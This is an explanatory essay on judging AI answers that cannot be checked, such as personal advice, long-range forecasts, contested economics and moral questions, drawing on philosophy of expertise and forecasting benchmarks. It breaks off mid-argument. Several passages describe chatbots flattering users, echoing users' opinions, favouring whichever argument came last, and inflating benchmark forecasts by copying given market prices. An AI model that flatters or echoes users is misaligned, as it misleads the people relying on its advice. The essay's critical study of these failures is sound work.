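# Judging AI answers that cannot be checked: advice, forecasts and contested questions

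## Questions that leave nothing to check

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Testers usually measure how good such a system is by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many replies are correct. The agreed correct answer is called the ground truth. Many questions that people ask these systems have no ground truth. Someone who asks for advice about her own life, a forecast, or a verdict on a matter over which informed people disagree receives several well-ordered paragraphs and cannot look up whether they are right. Philosophers worked on a closely related problem long before chatbots existed, when they asked how a layperson can tell which experts deserve trust.

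Four questions show the range:

- (A) Should I leave my job to care for my father?
- (B) Will there still be work for translators in 2040?
- (C) Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?
- (D) Should assisted dying be legal?

### How common such questions are

The best figures are for questions like A. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is based on a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. An automated classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of that group, career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Anthropic excluded requests for opinions in general terms, so the 6% does not include questions worded like B, C and D.

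The share for ChatGPT depends heavily on how advice is defined. "Practical guidance" was the largest topic on individually managed accounts in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) as reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Most of that is not life advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the same category for the year to mid-2025, when tutoring made up 10.2% of all messages and how-to advice 8.5%. Relationships and personal reflection, which the paper files under another heading, made up 1.9%. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be about 50 million a day. The number of users has since passed 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

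In November 2026, the New York Times reported a much higher figure from an internal OpenAI document. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the Times report, the document puts life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. An employee gave the newspaper the document, and OpenAI has not published the figure. The document's category also differs from the earlier one, so the gap between 1.9% and 15% does not measure growth.

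*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of growth. It examines how people treat language models as authorities on subjective personal questions. One of its examples, "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?", is close to A. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, this kind of use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The study also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. The volunteers were often unaware of the habit, and said they were dissatisfied with it once they saw the analysis. The group is small, but its members' lack of awareness is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI for such questions.

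### What a check can reach

Suppose a daughter asks A, and the system advises her to leave, adding that her contract requires three months' notice. She can look up the notice period in her contract, so it is a checkable subclaim, which is a part of an answer that the asker can easily verify and whose truth bears on the conclusion. If the system also mentioned the year a carers' charity was founded, that would not be a checkable subclaim, because she could verify it just as easily but it would have no bearing on what she should do.

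If the notice period turns out to be wrong, she has to redo her timetable. If it is right, she knows when she could go, but whether she should go depends on things the contract doesn't cover: how long her father will need care, whether a brother or a paid carer could provide it, whether an employer would take her back at 55, and what she would think of herself in either case.

C works the same way. Anyone can look up the current minimum wage, and an answer that starts from the wrong wage is flawed. But the conclusion rests on an estimate of how many jobs a given rise removes or prevents, which is not in the wage table. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes exoteric from esoteric statements. Exoteric statements lie outside the field of expertise, and a layperson may be able to find out whether they are true. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and the layperson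 cannot assess them from personal knowledge. To accept a conclusion because of the argument itself, she would need good grounds for believing the premises and for believing that they support the conclusion. In C, the wage is exoteric, but the employment estimate is esoteric, as is the judgement that a result from one region applies to another.

The daughter may also treat the details she has verified as a sample of the system's care, and infer from them how good the rest of the answer is. This kind of spot-check works fairly well for lowering her trust, for example if the system misstates a contract it was given. Passing it is weak evidence that the rest is good, because reading a contract and weighing a father's needs against a career are different abilities. Success at one predicts success at the other only if the two are correlated, which she cannot test. Her sample is also biased, because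 it includes only what was easy to verify and leaves out the hard part of the answer.

### Why the check is missing

In B the outcome comes too late, because the student has to choose a degree now. In 2040 anyone will be able to count the working translators, provided people agree on who counts as one (for example, whether someone who corrects machine output all day does). Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only have guessed whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will know. So the same statement is esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, objects that a simple prediction such as rain tomorrow is not esoteric when someone makes it, only not yet verifiable. The objection seems right about the claim in B, which any adult understands.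 It applies less to the grounds for the claim, since judging a forecast about the translation market before 2040 takes knowledge of that market.

In A, nobody ever observes what would have happened if the daughter had chosen differently. If she leaves her job and is content two years later, she still does not know how staying would have gone, and the same is true if she regrets leaving. In Goldman's example of expertise that outsiders can verify, a technician treats a faulty air-conditioning system and onlookers see it recover faster than untreated systems do. The family has no such comparison. Figures on other people who gave up work to care for a parent are of some help, but they are averages over other fathers and other jobs. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem in their own study, because they could not tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person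 would have asked instead.

For C, many outcomes are already known, because governments keep raising minimum wages and statisticians keep counting jobs. But experts disagree about what the numbers show, and a layperson who hears one economist say yes and another say no cannot settle the matter by reading the studies herself.

In D, people disagree about what makes an answer correct. Two people could agree on every fact about how existing assisted dying laws have worked and still reach opposite conclusions, because one gives most weight to a person's control over her own death and the other to a prohibition on killing. They could not settle which weighting is right by collecting more data.

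Real questions combine these obstacles. A contains a forecast (how the father's illness will run) and a moral question (what a child owes a parent). C involves a path not taken, since the number of jobs lost to a wage rise is the difference between employment after the rise and what it would have been without it. Much of the public argument over D is about predictions, such as whether old or disabled people would come under pressure to die, and evidence does bear on those. Even B, which looks like the cleanest of the four, requires a definition of "work for translators". It therefore helps to separate an answer into its parts before deciding how far to trust it, because some parts may deserve more confidence than others.

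### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Someone who cannot test an answer can still try to assess its source. Goldman studied the hardest form of this task, which he calls the novice/2-experts problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and the novice either has no opinions in their field or does not trust her own enough to choose between them. Goldman lists five sources of evidence she might use, without claiming the list is complete. Each is less useful when the adviser is a chatbot and the question is one of the four above.

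Even when the novice cannot judge the premises of the experts' arguments, she may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never does. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quickness and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A chatbot is fluent whether or not it is right, and it usually answers with no rival to rebut it. If the user asks for the opposing case, the same system writes both sides.

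She can ask whether other experts agree, which helps to the extent that they reached their views independently. On C, the experts disagree with each other. On A, no experts have studied this father and daughter. Agreement from a second chatbot is doubtful evidence, because the two may well have learned from much the same text.

Goldman counts degrees and professional accreditation as appraisals by third parties, and the published test scores of AI systems are a rough counterpart. Chatterji and colleagues name two common ways of evaluating chatbots. One uses sets of questions with known answers, and the other asks people which of two responses they prefer. Questions A to D have no known answers, so the first method doesn't test systems on questions like them. The second measures which responses people like, and these may not be the ones that are good for them.

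Evidence of interests and biases is often among the easier kinds for a novice to find. Goldman cites research by Friedberg and colleagues on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Someone using a chatbot can know that a company wants her to come back, but a bias in her own favour is harder to spot. Anthropic's researchers want Claude to avoid telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", but a person who has half decided to resign is badly placed to recognise that answer as biased.

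Goldman thinks that the last item, the track record, may be the novice's best source. An expert who is repeatedly right about claims that outsiders could not assess at the time must know something they do not. He concedes that a juror has no opportunity to look up the witnesses' records. For B, the record does not exist yet. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so it has no fourteen-year-old forecasts to grade. The product has also run on a series of models since then, and an older model's successes are only indirect evidence about its successor. For A, nobody knows what would count as a success, and for D, whoever keeps the record has to take a side before counting any answer as right.

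### Cognitive islands

Goldman argues that once novices have verified some experts by their track records, they can reasonably extend trust to the people whom those experts train or vouch for. This chain of trust has to start with experts whom novices can check, and Nguyen's paper is about domains where there may be none.

Nguyen calls a domain obvious if an average adult can recognise success in it. A car owner needs no mechanical knowledge to see that a mechanic has fixed a car that would not start. A domain is subtle if non-experts have no such test. Nguyen, who is not an expert in number theory, cannot tell a good proof in that field from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle domain through its links to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can tell whether a reactor works. A subtle domain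 with no link to any field that outsiders can test is a cognitive island. Only experts can recognise other experts there, so Nguyen considers a novice looking for advice helpless, although he does not conclude that expert testimony is useless to everyone.

His likeliest candidates for islands are morality and aesthetics. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and no non-moral field seems to depend on the results of moral inquiry the way engineering depends on physics. He also mentions philosophy and, more hesitantly, macroeconomics, as a field that may be subtle. He does not try to prove that any of these is an island, and he allows for degrees. Before the mortgage crash, the tests and links in high finance were so obscure that for a time it functioned much like an island. He suggests calling such cases "cognitive swamps".

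B is not on an island by these conditions, because everyone will eventually be able to check the result. In the meantime, shorter-term forecasts can show whether a forecaster is any good, though perhaps not whether she is good at forecasting fourteen years ahead. C is closer to a swamp. A layperson cannot grade a study of employment effects, so the field is subtle for her, but it is not fully isolated. When a finance ministry builds such estimates into its revenue forecasts, the public can compare those forecasts with actual revenue. But so many other things affect revenue that an accurate forecast is poor evidence for any one estimate behind it.

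If morality meets both conditions, so does D, at least in the part that remains once people agree on the facts. Its empirical parts, such as how often doctors break the rules where the practice is legal, belong to what Nguyen calls the mainland. A divides similarly. Outsiders have ordinary ways to test an accountant or a care adviser, and the island, if there is one, begins where the daughter weighs her duty to her father against her own life. But on that part she does not fit Goldman's description of a novice, someone with no opinions in the field or no confidence in them. The chatbot has only what she typed, but she also knows her father and something about what she could live with.

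## What it can mean for such an answer to be reliable

A daughter who wonders whether the answer to A is reliable could mean at least seven things by "reliable". Some are properties of a single answer, but others are properties of a set of answers or of the process that produced them, so she cannot judge those from one reply.

| Meaning | What has the property | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
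| Truth-tracking: the answers follow the facts, and would change if the facts did | The process | The system predicts the end of translation work whatever the market is doing |
| Calibration: stated probabilities match frequencies | A set of answers with probabilities | Of the things it calls 70% likely, 40% happen |
| Sound process: the source finds the relevant considerations, weighs them and concludes from them | The process | It never asks whether anyone else could look after the father |
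| Consistency: the answers fit one another | A set of answers | Its verdict on assisted dying depends on which side's argument came last |
| Agreement with experts | One answer, compared with what competent people think | It contradicts nearly everyone who has studied the question |
| Value concordance: the recommendation fits what the informed advisee cares about | One answer, for one person | It puts salary first for someone who cares most about time with her father |
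| Fair representation: the competing positions get fair treatment, a notion with several rival definitions | One answer, or a set of answers to opposed sides | One side's case gets a page and the other's a sentence |

Truth-tracking is closest to what people ordinarily mean by reliability. It would be enough for B, since a source whose forecasts follow what the translation market actually does deserves the student's trust on that subject. It is necessary but not enough for A, because a correct account of the father's illness doesn't settle what his daughter should do. Truth-tracking is also hard to observe, since it concerns what the source would have answered if the facts had been different.

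Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a source to be useful. If rain falls on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the usual measure for forecasts, rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. A badly calibrated source can still be useful if its errors are regular. For example, if a student knows that events generally happen 70% of the time when a forecaster gives them a 90% chance, she can correct the forecasts herself.

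A sound process matters for all four questions, because without one a good answer is luck. But it is not enough, since an adviser can reason carefully from false information. Consistency is also necessary, in a limited sense. If a source gives opposite verdicts on the same facts, either at least one verdict is wrong or the question is so close that the source should not have given either with any confidence.

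Whether trust requires the last three depends on the question. Agreement with experts is relevant to C but unavailable for A. Value concordance is essential to A but irrelevant to B, since the number of translators working in 2040 does not depend on what the student hopes. Fair representation matters for D, but an answer could describe every position on assisted dying fairly and still not give a legislator a recommendation.

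### Four advisers

Suppose the daughter writes that she has wanted to resign for months, and the system replies that resigning would be brave and right. The reply fits her stated wishes, but value concordance requires a fit with what she would care about once informed, and she may not have considered how hard it would be to return to her profession at 55. If the system would have praised her for staying had she sounded reluctant to resign, it is flattering her, and its advice is no evidence about what she should do, even if resigning happens to be best for her.

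An AI that tells everyone with a sick parent to give up work and care for them would pass every test of consistency, because its answer never changes with the wording or the day. But its advice would ignore relevant circumstances, since it would say the same to a woman whose father beat her and to one whose brother has already moved in to help.

Someone might guess how many translators will still be working in 2040 and turn out to be right. The answer would be true, but the guess would not have been based on anything about the translation market. If a thousand people each choose at random among ten ranges that cover every possibility, about a hundred will be right, and none of them will deserve more trust next time.

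The remaining case, in which well-reasoned advice turns out badly, causes the most trouble in practice. A careful adviser asks about the father's prognosis, the family's savings and the daughter's own wishes, and recommends a year of unpaid leave. Four months later her employer goes bankrupt, which nobody could have foreseen, and colleagues who stayed at work have found new jobs while she has not.

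### Good decisions with bad outcomes

People tend to mark down an adviser when sound advice turns out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed this in experiments designed to remove any good reason for doing so. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. One described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version and killed the man in another. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable).

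The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, well apart. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failed one higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

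The decision was the same in both versions. If survivors could expect to live to 70, the operation offered relief from pain and an average of 13.8 more years of life (92% of 15), compared with 10 years without it. Someone whose greatest fear was dying on the operating table might reasonably refuse those odds, but the patient's later death doesn't change them. Whether a decision is good depends on the probabilities and values at the time, and the actual outcome is only one of the possibilities the decision-maker had to weigh.

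A student might suspect that a physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, this time with money, in which a fair roulette wheel settled each result and the person choosing had no extra information. One man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the certain $200, a choice they rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

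The researchers asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count when people judge a decision. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias anyway. The original sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found again that outcomes affected ratings of decision quality in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication with 692 online participants. The replication dropped the design that had let people remember their earlier ratings.

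Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey call the effect a bias only when the judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. When an aircraft crashes, it is sensible to suspect that someone ignored a warning that outsiders never saw. People can also learn about probabilities from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. Neither reason applies much to the daughter, because she can reread what she told the system and how it used that information, and she will decide this question only once. If her father's illness progresses much faster than the system predicted, she has some reason to doubt its medical estimate, but the bankruptcy gives her no reason to doubt any of its advice.

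### McGrath's missing check

For the moral part of A and D, the trouble goes deeper than a late or noisy outcome. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that people cannot identify moral experts even if such experts exist. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, a critical reply, sets out her reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To certify someone as a moral expert, we need evidence that she gets moral questions right more often than other people do.
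2. Strong evidence of that kind would come from an independent check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting things right.
3. Morality has no such check.
4. The usual credentials do not replace it. Moral philosophers have studied the disputed questions thoroughly without converging on answers, and the people whom different traditions regard as wise disagree with one another.
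5. So we are in no position to say who the moral experts are, even if we happen to be among them.

In practice, people check moral answers against their own moral judgement. McGrath (2023), in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, observes that we tend to credit people with an unusually accurate sense of right and wrong when they agree with us on specific issues. Chatbots make this problem worse, because one that repeats each user's opinions back to them will pass the test with every user, including users who disagree with each other.

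Testing a moral adviser on uncontroversial questions can rule out bad advisers, but it cannot rank those that pass or show which to trust on hard questions. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and nobody should take moral advice from a source that gets this wrong. But thoughtful supporters and opponents of legal assisted dying give the same answer about torture and still disagree about assisted dying. The test is even weaker for a language model, because the text it learned from is full of agreed verdicts on familiar cases.

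Sherman replies that we can look for signs of error instead of expertise. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' moral judgement, and McGrath concedes this. No independent check shows that financial interest makes moral views less accurate, but it distorts judgement in fields where we can check, which supports expecting the same in morality. False beliefs about race were another reason to discount the defenders of slavery. McGrath responds by asking for a current controversy in which one side plainly depends on bias, bad arguments or false information. Sherman tentatively suggests the legal recognition of same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women.

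This reply seems right, and it applies well to chatbots, whose makers have known commercial interests. But it only gives reasons to trust a source less. Finding no bias in a source does not show that it judges well, and some people on each side of D have nothing to gain.

McGrath herself allows that evidence can bear on moral beliefs. In her example, a woman believes that her neighbour is a good person and that some practice is seriously wrong. If she learns that the neighbour engages in it, she may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. McGrath also thinks that comparing our moral opinions with those of people around us can improve our judgement over time. But in both cases the revision depends on another moral belief (that the neighbour is good, or that the community's views are mostly sound), so neither provides the outside check that premise 3 rules out. They do support a modest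 use of a chatbot, as a source of one more opinion whose reasons the user examines.

### If there are no moral facts

This leaves open whether there is any moral truth for an expert to know. Moral realists hold that there is. Singh, a philosopher, divides realism into three claims: moral judgements can be true or false, some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. On this view D has a correct answer even if nobody can prove it, and a reliable source is one whose verdicts tend to match such answers. Realism readily explains how whole societies could have been wrong about slavery.

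It also makes the lack of recognised experts harder to explain, a puzzle McGrath discusses in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If morality is a field of facts like other fields, it is odd that people readily take an expert's word on geology but are so reluctant to do so on right and wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a reply to the puzzle, argues that people are reluctant because they see others as their equals in moral matters, and deferring to an equal would look suspicious in any field.

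Evolution poses a separate challenge to realists. Animals that feel bound to care for their young leave more descendants, whether or not caring for them is morally good. As *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (2023) puts the challenge, it would then be an incredible coincidence if natural selection had given us accurate moral beliefs. If the challenge succeeds, it also applies to language models, since they learn morality from what people have written.

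Anti-realists deny at least one of Singh's three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes one position on which moral disagreements are clashes of sensibility with no fact at issue, and another on which moral facts exist but only relative to a social group. If the clash-of-sensibility view is right, no source can track the truth about D, and the first row of the table does not apply to its moral part. An answer can still be at fault if it rests on a false claim about how often doctors break the rules, contradicts the source's answer to a parallel case, or misdescribes what the other side believes. If moral facts are instead relative to groups, a source can be right or wrong about them, but a chatbot with users in many countries has no single group to be right about. This view also awkwardly implies that an early abolitionist in a society that accepted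 slavery was mistaken.

Realists and anti-realists about morality can run many of the same tests on a chatbot, such as whether it is consistent and reasons soundly. Realists treat these qualities as indirect evidence that a source is near the truth, while many anti-realists see them as a large part of what moral reliability could be. The two groups would respond differently to a dogmatist who is well informed, coherent and untroubled by any consequence of his principle. These anti-realists can reject his values as firmly as a realist can, but they cannot call him mistaken about a moral fact that is independent of anyone's values.

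### What evaluators of language models take as the standard

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. Most, 52, compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Twenty-eight measured consistency, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. They reject reference standards for most complex moral problems, because reasonable people disagree about these problems and different ways of combining their opinions produce different "correct" answers.

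Snoswell and colleagues instead propose the standard that people in a diverse society apply to each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This standard avoids declaring one side of D correct, but someone still has to use moral judgement to decide which verdicts are acceptable. It also requires adequate reasons, and none of the 69 evaluations examined whether a model's stated reasons were what led to its verdict.

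Another objection in the survey is that nearly all test cases come with the morally important facts already picked out. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), models did better than lay people on standard short cases, but several did worse when the researchers buried the relevant features among other details. When people ask about their own lives, the relevant features are usually buried in the same way.

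In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and academia, published a broader proposal in *Nature*. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* uses moral competence as its standard and distinguishes it from moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has absorbed the published dilemmas and the commentary on them could perform well without competence.

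The roadmap therefore calls for unfamiliar cases in which testers vary one detail at a time. The verdict on a lie to a spouse should depend on whether the lie conceals a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The roadmap has no decisive test for differences between cultures, and it suggests an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

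Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable, and says the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Its author says the best way to see this is to give a capable model moral problems. That is worth doing, but readers who do it are checking the answers against their own moral judgement, which is the procedure McGrath describes.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, base a large experiment on the distinction between relevant and irrelevant details. Several of them also worked on the roadmap. By their standard, a model should change its judgement when it learns something morally relevant and keep it when only the presentation changes. This can be tested without deciding which verdict is correct. They compare a model that fails this standard to a calculator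 that gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. Anyone can see that the calculator is faulty without an answer key, because the two results should match.

The researchers simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models: two versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Irrelevant remarks about the weather did not change the models' recommendations, but reversing the order of the arguments for and against an action flipped the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When the arguments came in separate messages, the models tended to favour the later one. Some inconsistency is acceptable because the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, but a consistent bias towards the latest argument is harder to excuse than random variation.

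The user's stated opinion shifted the final judgements of the GPT and Gemini models by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale, but had no significant effect on Claude's. One of the four models under test scored the answers, and on a sample its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time. The conversations were scripted and had at most five turns, so the figures may not apply to a long exchange about someone's father.

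A model that never changed its answers would do perfectly on the irrelevant changes, so the experiment also added relevant ones. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, Claude hardly changed its answer when given a new reason for an action, though it did respond to new reasons against. That could be stubbornness or justified caution about risky actions. Deciding which requires a moral judgement about how much the new reasons should have counted.

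## Forecasts that resolve late or never

The student who asks B cannot wait until 2040 to grade the forecast she gets, but she can check how AI systems have done on forecasts that have already come due. The best systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. How much she can infer from this about the translator forecast depends on how the scoring works and how closely her question resembles the ones in the tests.

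### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score of a single forecast is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts of 70% and seven of the events happen. Each of those seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.10, so the average is 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

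This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet she barely beats someone who says 50% every time. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) splits the score into two parts that explain why. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that did not. Lower is better for both. The table applies this split to four ways of forecasting the same ten events.

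| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 100% for five that all happen, 40% for five of which two happen | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts only sunrises will score close to 0, the best possible score, so a Brier score means little until other forecasters have answered the same questions or someone has adjusted the score for difficulty.

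### How many outcomes it takes

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a system is well calibrated. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that fewer translators will be employed next year, and the number rises. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, but a perfectly calibrated system's 70% forecasts also fail three times in ten. If the student initially thinks it equally likely that the system is calibrated and that its 70% forecasts come true only half the time, this outcome should lower her confidence in its calibration from 50% to about 38%. If the number had fallen, her confidence should have risen to about 58%.

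A standard calculation shows that it takes about 47 outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% forecasts come true half the time. This allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference that is not there and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the poorer forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, it takes about 180 outcomes.

Both figures assume that the outcomes are independent. Forty-seven forecasts about jobs in 2040 might all fail for the same reason, such as AI improving faster than the forecaster expected, and they would then provide little more evidence than one forecast.

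### AI systems and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have forecast exceptionally well on many questions. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The main evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024). Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities.

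The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16), since only a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a difference. This doesn't prove that the systems forecast as well as the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

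Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied later that month in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the humans in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams and revise as news comes in. That is a good objection to the claim that AI has matched the best humans can do, but it matters less to the student, who is not choosing between a chatbot and a team of superforecasters.

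Its complaint about the questions matters more to her. One of the market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle. Good Judgment's clients ask about new risks and situations with little data. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. It would update the human baseline but might not change the kind of question.

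### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with each market question, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts in the self-published *The Copier Line* and calculated how an entrant would score by submitting the market price unchanged. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. On ForecastBench's 100-point index, submitting the price alone would score about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

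ForecastBench also tests some basic models, without research tools, with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, while always answering 50% would score 50. So for these models, nearly all the apparent skill on market questions came from the price. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. The superforecasters saw the prices too. But B has no market price, so a system that depends on one would have nothing to start from.

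The analysis also shows that the superforecasters' result on market questions comes from only 57 resolved questions, and the 95% interval for their advantage over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354 Brier points. Cassi's advantage is only 0.0047 points larger, and Cassi answered none of the same questions. If the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters varied from question to question about as much as the superforecasters' advantage over the market does, establishing a gap that small would take well over a thousand shared questions.

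### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have also done well in open competition with humans. The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a seasonal tournament, and on September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A developer in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

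Luck matters a lot in a tournament of this size. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post the blogger Scott Alexander wrote before the summer tournament ended, puts the number of questions at about fifty. By the time of the post, Preseen, a start-up whose system had come third in the spring, had fallen to around 40th, and Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot did win, but that result alone is almost no evidence of how good those forecasters are.

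*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches and says they cannot show that AI systems equal human forecasters. The entrants are not necessarily the best humans, and the tournament looks only about four months ahead. Still, the cup and ForecastBench results agree, and together they are strong evidence that the best AI systems are close to very good humans on short-range questions about public events.

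### Ordinary chatbots

Most people who ask about translators will type the question into ChatGPT or Claude rather than use the systems at the top of these tables.

The specialised systems usually run on the same models but add much more processing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, describes four added steps. The system searches for evidence in several rounds, makes several independent forecasts, uses a supervising program to reconcile them, and then statistically corrects the resulting probability for the model's known biases. A single chatbot reply involves few of these steps.

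Metaculus (2026) tests general models with one standard prompt. In February it reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. Later that year, Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models were about six months behind specialised ones and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Both dates are extrapolated from trends and they differ by about half a year, but both sources judged that general models still trailed the best human forecasters.

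Even tests of general models are easier than ordinary use, because the tester supplies a precise question and asks for a probability. A student may instead ask "will there still be work for translators?" and be told that demand is likely to shrink but human expertise will stay valuable. Nobody could score that reply in 2040, because almost any outcome would fit it.

### From scored questions to unscored ones

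A user who relies on these results for her own question is making an inference with three steps:

1. The system is accurate on questions that people have scored.
2. My question is like those questions.
3. So its answer to my question deserves similar trust.

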